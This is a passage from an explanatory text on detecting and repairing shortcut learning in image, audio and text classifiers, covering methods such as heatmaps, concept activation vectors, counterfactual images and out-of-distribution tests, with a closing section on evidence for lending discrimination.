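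Researchers call a classifier's reliance on the wrong feature the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Investigators found that the horse was responding to cues that his trainer unknowingly gave through body language (recounted in Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024, *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*).

Training on more data does not remove the problem. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) notes that even foundation models, with their vast and varied training data, pick up shortcuts. Foundation models for examining tissue samples, for example, have learned differences between scanners and between the ways laboratories prepare slides.

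Eight procedures can help find shortcuts. Splitting test results, editing inputs and testing for a concept check an existing suspicion. Heatmaps, clustering, counterfactual images and outside data can also reveal a feature that nobody suspected.

### List the suspects

The easiest procedure is to ask the people who know how the data were produced what could reveal the label. They can trace a case from the patient to the file and list whatever might differ between the classes, such as the hospital, department, device, staff markings, image processing, date and any treatment already under way. For X-rays, the people to ask include the technicians who place the markers and position the patients. Even an administrative detail can matter. Liu and colleagues mention a breast cancer contest in which the organisers had left patient ID numbers in the data, and the numbers were highly correlated with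 malignancy.

If the data has hundreds of named fields, a program can make the first list of fields to check. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, did this for models that identify which application or malware produced some encrypted network traffic. Their program calculates each field's adjusted mutual information, a score for how much the field reduces uncertainty about the label after allowing for chance. The score is about 0 for an unrelated field and 1 for one that matches the labels exactly. The marker on the X-rays would score about 0.53. Experts then judge whether each of the highest-scoring fields could have a real connection to the label. A timestamp, for example, may identify a mobile app in one dataset and be useless elsewhere. Wang and colleagues applied the method to 19 public datasets.

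A shortcut may not appear near the top of a list that ranks fields by their individual association with the label, because a field that predicts the label only in combination with another field can score zero on its own.

The bigger limitation is that experts don't list what they haven't noticed. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to tell whether an X-ray from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward. It classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The researchers looked through the images only after seeing this result, and discovered that the emergency department's scanners stored them with inverted colours, so that air looked white.

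### Split the test results

Once someone suspects that a classifier relies on the wrong feature, they can record which test cases have that feature and calculate accuracy separately for each combination of feature and label, as in the table above.

The best-known example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that most of the pneumothorax images in a widely used dataset show a drain, and that a classifier did far worse on the cases without one than its overall result suggested. Those cases matter most because a patient with a drain is already being treated.

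A classifier can do worse on one group without relying on the wrong feature. For example, it might miss more collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) in patients without chest drains because those collapses are smaller and harder to see. It therefore helps to look at the model's scores as well as its errors. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models gave consistently higher probabilities of pneumothorax when a drain was present, in both men and women, and whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. A difference in difficulty alone would not explain the higher scores for patients with no pneumothorax.

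Splitting requires little computing, but someone has to label every test case for the suspected feature, and the groups that matter are often tiny. A random test set of 200 X-rays from the marker example has only about 10 diseased cases without the marker. If a model gets seven of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such cases is about 35% to 93%. Developers may have to collect more of these cases deliberately. Splitting also cannot detect differences in the image signal that nobody logged, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) stresses.

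### Edit the input

Splitting the test cases by a feature can show that the model's answers correlate with it. To find out whether the feature causes the answers, testers can add, remove or swap it in a set of test cases, leave everything else unchanged, and record how much the output changes. They should also make control edits, such as swapping random patches of the same size, because a model may react to any edit.

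DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied this procedure to a kind of model that many groups built early in the pandemic. Those groups took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this set-up with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the label perfectly.

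The two sources used different styles of laterality marker, the letter or token that marks the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. They compared this with 1,000 random swaps. None of these lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. Because the test used one pair of images, it shows that a marker can outweigh the model's other evidence, but not how often this happens.

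A more drastic edit is to remove everything that ought to matter and see whether the model still succeeds. Liu and colleagues tried this on the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of recordings for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech. In it, patients and healthy people describe a drawing to an interviewer. A model trained on the full recordings was right 97.2% of the time. A model trained on only the silent parts, joined together and without information about how long the pauses lasted, was right 98.9% of the time.

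In a second experiment, a model trained on the participants' voices still classified people correctly 83.1% of the time from the interviewer's voice alone. Liu and colleagues concluded that background noise and other recording conditions differed between patients and healthy people. When they reduced the noise and equalised the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1% on silence and to 82% on full recordings, the latter being about the same as on other datasets. Some earlier studies had reported much higher accuracy on the original recordings, including one that reported 94.2%.

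*All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) repeats the silence test on five other collections and measures performance by weighted F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. One collection contains only people who stutter, so the model had to predict where the recording took place. The table gives the results for one of the paper's three sets of sound features.

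| Collection | Model predicts | Speakers | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

This evidence is weaker than the Pitt result. In the depression data, always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66, so a score of 0.74, with or without speech, is only a modest improvement. The dysarthria result depends on about three people, because a fifth of the speakers were held out for testing. The recording-site result is harder to dismiss because it directly shows that silence can identify the place of recording. If one clinic recorded the patients and another recorded the healthy people, a model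 could use the recording site to tell the two groups apart.

Removing one suspected feature may not be enough. On the dysarthria data, Shapley values indicated that the model relied mostly on loudness, which depends partly on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. Jouaiti and Ma equalised the loudness, but a model given only silence still scored 0.92. They don't claim to know which other cues it used. Editing works best for features that testers can remove cleanly, such as a marker. A scanner's faint noise pattern or a patient's age is much harder to remove.

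### Look at heatmaps of single cases

A heatmap, or saliency map, is an attribution with an image's pixels as the features, shown in colour. One common method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance already assigned to unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i in the previous layer contributed to unit j. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. When the calculation reaches the pixels, their relevances add up to the original score.

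*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known shortcut found this way. The paper compares a neural network with a classifier based on an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both were tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They performed almost equally on horses, with average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older classifier. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's heatmap for one photograph highlighted the bottom left corner, where a line of text gave the photo's source.

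About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network's prediction. The older classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water under them. For a shipwreck on land, its top prediction was an aeroplane.

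Computing a heatmap is quick, but an expert has to look at each one, which limits how many cases can be checked. Heatmaps are also hard to interpret because they show where the evidence was, and the viewer has to guess what it was. Zech and colleagues divided X-rays from one hospital into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. When a heatmap highlights the lungs, the model may therefore have used traces of the scanner there rather than signs of disease, and a viewer who expects it to read the lungs will still find the heatmap plausible.

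Some shortcuts have no location for a heatmap to highlight. Bender and colleagues point out that heatmaps can miss a model's sensitivity to colour or size, and that they cannot show something that is absent. In the marker example, the model calls an X-ray healthy because it has no marker, so a heatmap cannot show the reason for half of its answers. The choice of heatmap method also matters, because some fail the randomisation test described earlier.

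### Cluster many heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues designed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to reduce the number of heatmaps that people have to inspect. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, which links each one to those most like it and divides the resulting network where the links are weakest.
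4. Look for a large jump between neighbouring eigenvalues, a series of numbers that the clustering produces. A jump suggests how many clearly separate groups there are. A person then inspects those groups.

The method found that the older classifier used four strategies to identify horse photographs. The classifier recognised some photos by the horse and rider, some by hurdles and other signs of a riding event, and the rest by the source tag. The method counted the tag as two strategies because it appeared in different places in upright and wide photographs.

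SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound in the horse test. The network accepted only square images, so the developers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut.

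The split between upright and wide photographs shows that the method compares heatmaps largely by position, so it may not group images together if technicians put a marker in a different place each time. Delzer and Bender found that it also works poorly when features are complex or one group is very rare. Testers can instead cluster the network's internal representations of the images. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes that training tends to make networks discard irrelevant variation, so these representations may hardly show the differences testers are looking for.

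For audio classifiers, a program can group explanations by meaning. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) cut each clip into pieces a tenth of a second long, silenced different pieces to see which mattered to the classifier, and kept the most important 10%. Six AI models described what remained, and a language model condensed the descriptions of 30 clips into a few recurring concepts. The researchers kept only the concepts that came up for at least three of the models.

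The researchers tested the method on five classifiers trained with a misleading companion sound, such as laughter in every applause clip. Four of the five had learned the companion sound as a shortcut. The classifier for liquids, trained on clips with women speaking, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in average recall when the speech was absent. The method clearly exposed three of the four shortcuts. For the fourth, in a bird classifier that relied on wind, it produced only "continuous sound". It also listed "beep" as a concept for applause in a classifier trained without the laughter. Half of those clips contained music, and the researchers think the models describing the clips mislabeled abruptly cut-off music as a beep. Someone therefore still has to listen to the clips before trusting the label.

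### Test for a named concept

A doctor may want to know whether the model relies on the marker in general, which no single heatmap can show. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a model that recognises doctors in photographs. A map of important pixels doesn't show whether that model uses the concept "woman".

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced concept activation vectors for such questions. To test for the marker, an analyst collects X-rays that have it and a random set for comparison. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations, the numbers that the units in one layer produce. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the activations from X-rays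 with the marker.

The next step is to find out whether moving in that direction raises the model's score for disease:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations for X-ray x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards "marker" raises the score. The analyst calculates S for many diseased X-rays and reports the share with a positive S. To rule out chance, the analyst repeats the test with different random sets and compares the results with those from vectors built from random images alone.

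The method needs access to the inside of the network, which a hospital that buys its software may not have. It also tests only the concepts that someone thinks of, and the examples of a concept may share other features that the analyst didn't intend. If all the X-rays with the marker came from one hospital, the vector may represent that hospital's scanner or its sicker patients. It is safer to use pairs of X-rays that differ only in the marker, which the analyst can make by editing. The result describes only small changes in one layer, so it is worth checking with a full edit of the image.

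### Generate counterfactual images

Testers can use a program to find an edit that changes the classifier's answer, instead of choosing the edit themselves. They train a generative model on similar images and use it to make a realistic variant of the original image, one that the classifier puts in the other class. A person then compares the two images and judges whether the relevant feature has changed.

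Bender and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that recognises blond hair. Few of the blond people in its training data were men. When the program alters a picture of a blond woman so that the classifier no longer detects blond hair, it sometimes produces a blond man. The hair is still blond, which shows that the classifier was using the person's sex. Someone judging the pictures can notice this knowing only what blond hair looks like, without suspecting a particular shortcut beforehand.

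DeGrave and colleagues used a related method on their X-rays, training a pair of generative networks to make COVID-negative images look positive and positive images look negative. The networks made the lungs more or less opaque, which matches a real sign of the disease, but they also often added or removed laterality markers and changed the edges of the images. Because the networks had learned the differences between the two sets of images without reference to the classifier, the researchers also checked that the altered images reliably changed the classifier's answer.

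This is one of the slower procedures, because each of these generative networks took about a week to train on one graphics processor, compared with about five hours for a classifier. When several features of an image change at once, as they did here, testers still have to edit each one separately to learn which mattered. The procedure can also miss a shortcut if the generator cannot draw it. A generated image can be a poor guide to what the classifier uses even when it looks entirely natural, as many now do. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones.

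### Test on data from elsewhere

A shortcut often stops working in a new place, so testers run the unchanged model on cases from an institution that contributed no training data and investigate any fall in performance.

Zech and colleagues tested pneumonia classifiers this way, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

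The first figure was high largely because the model told the two hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data but only 20% of the other images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, gave an AUROC of 0.861. Within each hospital, where this ranking doesn't help, the trained model reached only 0.805 and 0.733. The model could easily have learned to recognize the hospital, because a similar network did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from both. Metal tokens that technicians put on patients made this easier.

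The researchers built five training sets to test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same overall pneumonia rate. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
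| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more closely the hospital was associated with the diagnosis in the training data, the better the model scored on familiar hospitals and the worse it scored in Indiana. The balanced model had the lowest score on familiar hospitals and the highest in Indiana. This pattern is stronger evidence that the model relied on the hospital than a drop in performance alone would be, although the Indiana data had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are uncertain.

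The main difficulty with this procedure is finding enough labelled cases elsewhere. Performance can also fall even if the classifier relies on the right features, because the new hospital may define the disease differently or see milder cases. DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The gap remained both when the researchers tried simpler models and when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so shortcuts were the best explanation.

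A model can also pass an outside test by relying on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in how patients were positioned carried over from their first dataset to the Spanish one, so some of the model's remaining performance may have come from a shortcut. Chest drains are an even clearer case, because doctors everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs. A model that detects drains could score well at every hospital that tests it and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Separating the results for patients with and without drains would expose the problem at any of those hospitals.

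## How well the tests for wrong features work

To measure how often the tests fail, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, as in the known-answer tests described earlier, and see whether an explanation method reveals it. They also run the method on models that don't use the shortcut, to check for false alarms. Published cases of discovered shortcuts can't show the failure rate, because they leave out the shortcuts that nobody found.

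### The 2022 experiment

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this for three tasks: judging bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class.

To check whether a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the answers switched to the planted class, they counted the model as defective. They counted a model as clean only if fewer than 10% of its answers switched for each of the three shortcuts.

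They tested four heatmap methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation), concept activation vectors, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on an answer. They compared heatmaps with a similarity score, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the range across the four heatmap methods for bone age.

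| Heatmaps compared | Useful result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective model's map and a map marking only the shortcut | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Defective and clean models, images without the shortcut | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Defective and clean models, images with the shortcut | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

A user who already suspected the tag could confirm it by looking at tagged images. The blur hardly showed up even for someone who knew about it.

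The second row represents a user who doesn't know about the shortcut and looks only at ordinary images. Guided backpropagation produced much the same maps for defective and clean models. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag, so their maps differed, but a user normally has no clean copy of the model to compare against.

The third row concerns false alarms. On tagged images, the clean models' heatmaps moderately resembled those of the defective models, so a user could easily have suspected a clean model of relying on the tag. For dog breeds, the clean models' heatmaps had similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.81 when compared with a map marking only the tag. The paper doesn't give the percentage of clean models that a user would wrongly reject.

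Concept activation vectors were less prone to false alarms. They detected the tag and stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts by name, but were less reliable for the blur. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the bones of the wrist, the scores showed no sign of a problem. The researchers also tried finding concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but this isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples.

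The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a model before. One group received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
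|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led people to reject the defective model unless they had been warned, and even then only those who saw concept scores rejected it. Among people who saw no explanation, the warning lowered the rating of the clean model but not of the defective one, so telling reviewers to be suspicious does not replace a good test.

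*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a measure that works for every type of explanation and argued, more optimistically, that some methods may reveal even unknown shortcuts.

### Where a model looks and what it uses

The tag was easy to interpret on a heatmap because it was a separate object. Usually, the same patch of an image has a brightness, a texture and a shape, and the heatmap doesn't separate them. Take two neighbouring pixels with brightness x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and two invented models:

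Model A: x₁ + x₂ = 3 + 1 = 4

Model B: 2x₁ − 2x₂ = 6 − 2 = 4

Model A measures the patch's brightness, which may depend on the scanner, while model B measures the contrast within the patch, which might be the edge of a tumour. Against a black reference image, both models' attributions for the patch add up to 4, so the patch looks the same on any heatmap too coarse to show single pixels. A tester can tell the models apart by brightening both pixels in the patch by 1, which raises model A's score to 6 and leaves model B's at 4.

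### Newer tests

Recent methods search for shortcuts that nobody has named in advance. The audio method from Bolaños and colleagues, described earlier, exposed three of four planted shortcuts. It did not falsely flag the planted sounds in the six classifiers that had not learned them, but it listed some odd concepts for these classifiers, such as "explosion" for applause.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the search for wrong features in text classifiers. A language model proposes patterns in the text and writes each as a short program that returns yes or no. Statistical tests select the patterns that correlate with a label. A language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers measure whether the classifier becomes less confident in the label associated with that pattern.

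They tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, two small pretrained language models that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns that correlated with a label, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One of the ten was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Neither model relied on it, although its odds ratio was 10. So a strong correlation in the training data is a reason to test a model, but doesn't show that the model uses the pattern.

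To check for false alarms, Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 word patterns in classifiers of film reviews, where opinion words are valid evidence. The method correctly flagged none of them, though this result comes from only one training run per dataset. The method can find only patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes most differences in topic or style.

### Repairs and what they need

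After testers find a shortcut, developers can try to stop the model from using it. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, 900 fit the rule that a marker means disease and 100 are exceptions.

Developers can **reweight** the training images by counting each exception nine times, so that all four groups have equal weight and the marker no longer predicts disease. Group DRO, a common variant, keeps shifting weight during training towards the groups on which the model does worst. For both methods, developers need to know which training images have the marker. A large network may memorise the 100 exceptions and still use the marker for new patients.

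In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) uses this memorisation to find the exceptions without labels. A trained model handles the typical images with one shared rule but fits the exceptions individually, so a fixed disturbance to the inputs changes its answers on exceptions far more often. On Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, rebalancing with the detected exceptions raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using true group labels.

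Deep feature reweighting retrains only the final layer of the network, using equal numbers of images from each group. With the X-rays, that would be 50 from each. The method assumes that the network already detects the disease but gives the marker too much weight. Retraining works best with images the network hasn't seen, because it may already have memorised the others.

Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns from their search in place of hand-labelled groups. On a dataset of toxic comments, retraining the last layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with hand labels. On the sentence-comparison task, the same retraining lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 percentage points without making it more robust.

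**Removing a direction.** If developers have a concept activation vector for the marker, they can insert a step into the network that gives every image the same amount of "marker":

a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

Here a is the image's activations, v is the marker's direction (with length 1), and z is the average activations of images without the marker. To find v, developers need examples with and without the marker from the same class. The repair also removes useful information unless the directions for marker and disease are at right angles. If v is (1, 0) and the network represents disease along (0.6, 0.8), the repair shrinks a step of length 1 towards disease to 0.8. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, a method of this kind lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15 points. A gentler alternative is to retrain the network with a penalty for responding to the marker's direction.

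**Removing sparse features.** Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, divided a language model's activations into smaller parts that people can often interpret. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations x as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once:

x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

In this formula, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and ε(x) is the part that the features don't capture.

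Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so there were no exceptions to give extra weight. The researchers estimated which features most affected the classifier's output. A person judged which of these had nothing to do with the job, and the researchers set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each job.

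| Classifier | Correct profession | Worst-group accuracy | Output matches gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| Features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

In the last column, 50% means that the output gives no information about gender. The repaired classifier came close to one trained on balanced data, even though the developers had no such data to train on. The method needs a trained autoencoder, access to the model's internals and a person who can recognise the irrelevant features. The features left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and some of the shortcut could remain there.

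*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the human judgment with a language model or a probe trained to detect the shortcut. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the occupation task on three language models and got comparable results with fewer features and much less computing time. But everyone working on this task now knows that the shortcut is gender, so the task is a weak test of whether a method can find an unknown shortcut.

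**Teaching with counterexamples.** Bender and colleagues have a teacher label the counterfactual images described earlier, add them to the training data, and retrain the model. Suppose removing the marker from a diseased X-ray makes the model predict "healthy". A radiologist, acting as the teacher, sees that the lungs still show disease and labels the edited X-ray "diseased".

This repair requires no group labels and works even if the original data contain no exceptions, but it needs a good image generator and an expert's time. When Bender and colleagues substituted an older generator, the repair made no difference on two of three datasets. When the teacher answered at random, the model became no better than guessing.

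They also tested the repair on UNI, a foundation model for tissue images. The repair raised average accuracy across groups from 70.6% to 75.2% for a classifier built on UNI, and from 55.3% to 78.7% for a network trained from scratch. Pretraining made the classifier more accurate before the repair but didn't remove the need for one.

### A comparison under difficult conditions

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five repairs on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. The model had to judge the following (shortcuts in parentheses): the brightness of a square (the background), whether a person was smiling (the opacity of a watermark) or blond (gender), whether tissue contained cancer (the colours typical of each hospital), and whether an ovarian follicle was growing (follicle size).

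Each of the first four datasets had two versions, with 1,000 images per version. In the even version, the shortcut gave the right answer for 98% of the images in each class. In the lopsided version, 98% of one class lacked the shortcut feature, while half of the other class had it. The smallest groups had eight images for training and two for validation, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. The follicle dataset kept its natural imbalance.

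The table shows worst-group accuracy in six of the nine tests, when the methods that need group labels had correct ones.

| Test | No repair | Counterexamples | Direction penalised | Direction removed | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, even | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 50.3% | 4.8% |
| Smiling, even | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 34.1% |
| Blond, even | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
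| Tissue, even | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Tissue, lopsided | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

Delzer and Bender ranked the methods mainly by average accuracy across the four groups. By that measure, counterexamples came first in six of the nine tests and second in two, and penalising the direction was second best overall. By worst-group accuracy, counterexamples came first in only four tests.

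The comparison also favoured counterexamples in some ways. Delzer and Bender had helped develop the method, and their "teacher" was a model trained on balanced data, which a real developer wouldn't have. Last-layer retraining had to reuse images the network had memorised, and Group DRO started from a model that already relied on the shortcut. The results are good evidence that counterexamples can work with very little data, but not that they are generally the best repair.

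Four of the five repairs need group labels, so the researchers reran those four with labels from SpRAy, the heatmap-clustering method described earlier. Even though they knew which shortcut they were looking for, they got usable labels in only five of the nine tests, mostly by drawing the cluster boundaries by hand. In the smiling test, only 20% of the images they assigned to one small group belonged there. Some clusters followed features that nobody had planted, such as a black bar across some tissue images.

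Choosing the final model was another weak point. When a group has two validation images, a model that is right half the time on that group has a one-in-four chance of getting both right. A developer who tries many settings will probably find several models that got both right by luck, and may choose one of them. On the follicles, the penalty method with SpRAy labels had a lower average accuracy than the unrepaired model. Counterexamples failed on the imbalanced tissue data, and the researchers couldn't determine why.

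### Checking a repair

An improved average doesn't prove that a repair worked. In the even blond test, retraining the last layer raised average accuracy across groups from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered worst-group accuracy. Developers should report results for each group separately, on cases not used for training or for choosing the model.

They should then repeat the edit that exposed the shortcut. If swapping the marker still changes many answers, the repair has failed, even if accuracy is high. They should also check accuracy on valid cases, because a repair can remove useful information along with the shortcut.

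The repaired model may also have switched to a second shortcut. If developers equalise the colours in the tissue images, for example, the model could start using the black bar, which appeared in only one class. Testers therefore need to search the repaired model again, using a method that doesn't assume which feature is wrong. Bender and colleagues did this by generating new counterfactual images after their repair. Before the repair, the counterfactuals changed the size of a follicle or added make-up to a face. Afterwards, they changed the follicle's inner cells or the person's hair colour, which are the features the models should use. Testers can also check the model on data from another institution.

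Some repairs reduce one kind of error but increase another. Ravuru and Srivastava compared two repairs for the toxic-comment classifier, one based on their patterns and one based on single words. The pattern-based repair was more accurate on harmless comments that mentioned any of eight identity groups, but it missed more of the toxic comments about each group. Whether that is an improvement depends on which error does more harm.

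### What a clean result means

A test that finds no problem gives the strongest evidence when it targets a named feature. For example, if an auditor swaps the marker in 300 representative X-rays and none of the model's answers change, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the swap would change at most about 1% of answers on similar X-rays. This conclusion doesn't extend to other features or to hospitals with different equipment.

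A clean result from an open-ended search is weaker, and its value depends on how many shortcuts the method usually misses. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a classifier relies on an unknown shortcut. If the search method finds three shortcuts out of four and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to

(0.3 × 0.25) / (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7) ≈ 10%

The audio method found three of the four planted shortcuts, but with such a small sample, its true detection rate could be as low as one in five. At that rate, a model with a clean result would still have about a 26% chance of relying on a shortcut.

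An auditor can estimate the rate for a particular case by planting several kinds of shortcuts in copies of the model and running the same search on them. If the search finds a planted marker but misses a planted blur, the audit report should state both results. The hospital would then know that the search could have missed a difference in image sharpness between its scanners, and could test for that directly.

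## What explanations can show about discrimination

Discrimination is harder to establish than reliance on a shortcut, because a lender may be forbidden to use a feature even if it predicts repayment well. The evidence needed also depends on whether the complaint is that the model uses a protected characteristic, that it uses a proxy (a permitted feature that carries information about a protected characteristic), or that it produces unequal outcomes without a good reason.

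| Complaint | What settles it | Explanation of the model | Outcome statistics | Knowledge of causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a protected characteristic | The list of inputs, and whether the output changes when only the characteristic does | Needed, or access to run the model | Not enough | Not needed if the characteristic is an input |
| Uses a proxy | Whether the feature differs between groups, whether the model relies on it, and why it predicts the outcome | Needed to show reliance | Needed to link the feature to the group | Needed to tell a proxy from a valid feature |
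| Unequal outcomes without a good reason | The size of the gap, the business reason for it, and whether another model would do as well | Not needed to find the gap | Needed | Needed to judge some reasons |

American lawyers call the first complaint disparate treatment and the third disparate impact. The April 2026 rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B, but *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts have consistently found that the underlying statute covers it.

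Comparing approval rates cannot settle the first complaint. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a study of two credit-scoring models that made the same prediction for every case in the data. Gender influenced one model, while the other relied on features such as income and tax history.

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people in and around American lending about how firms run these checks. Most firms start by checking whether any feature is a protected characteristic and whether each has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. They then look for features that correlate highly with a protected group. Some firms keep red, yellow and green lists of features. Firms usually also review the outcomes of models that approve or price loans.

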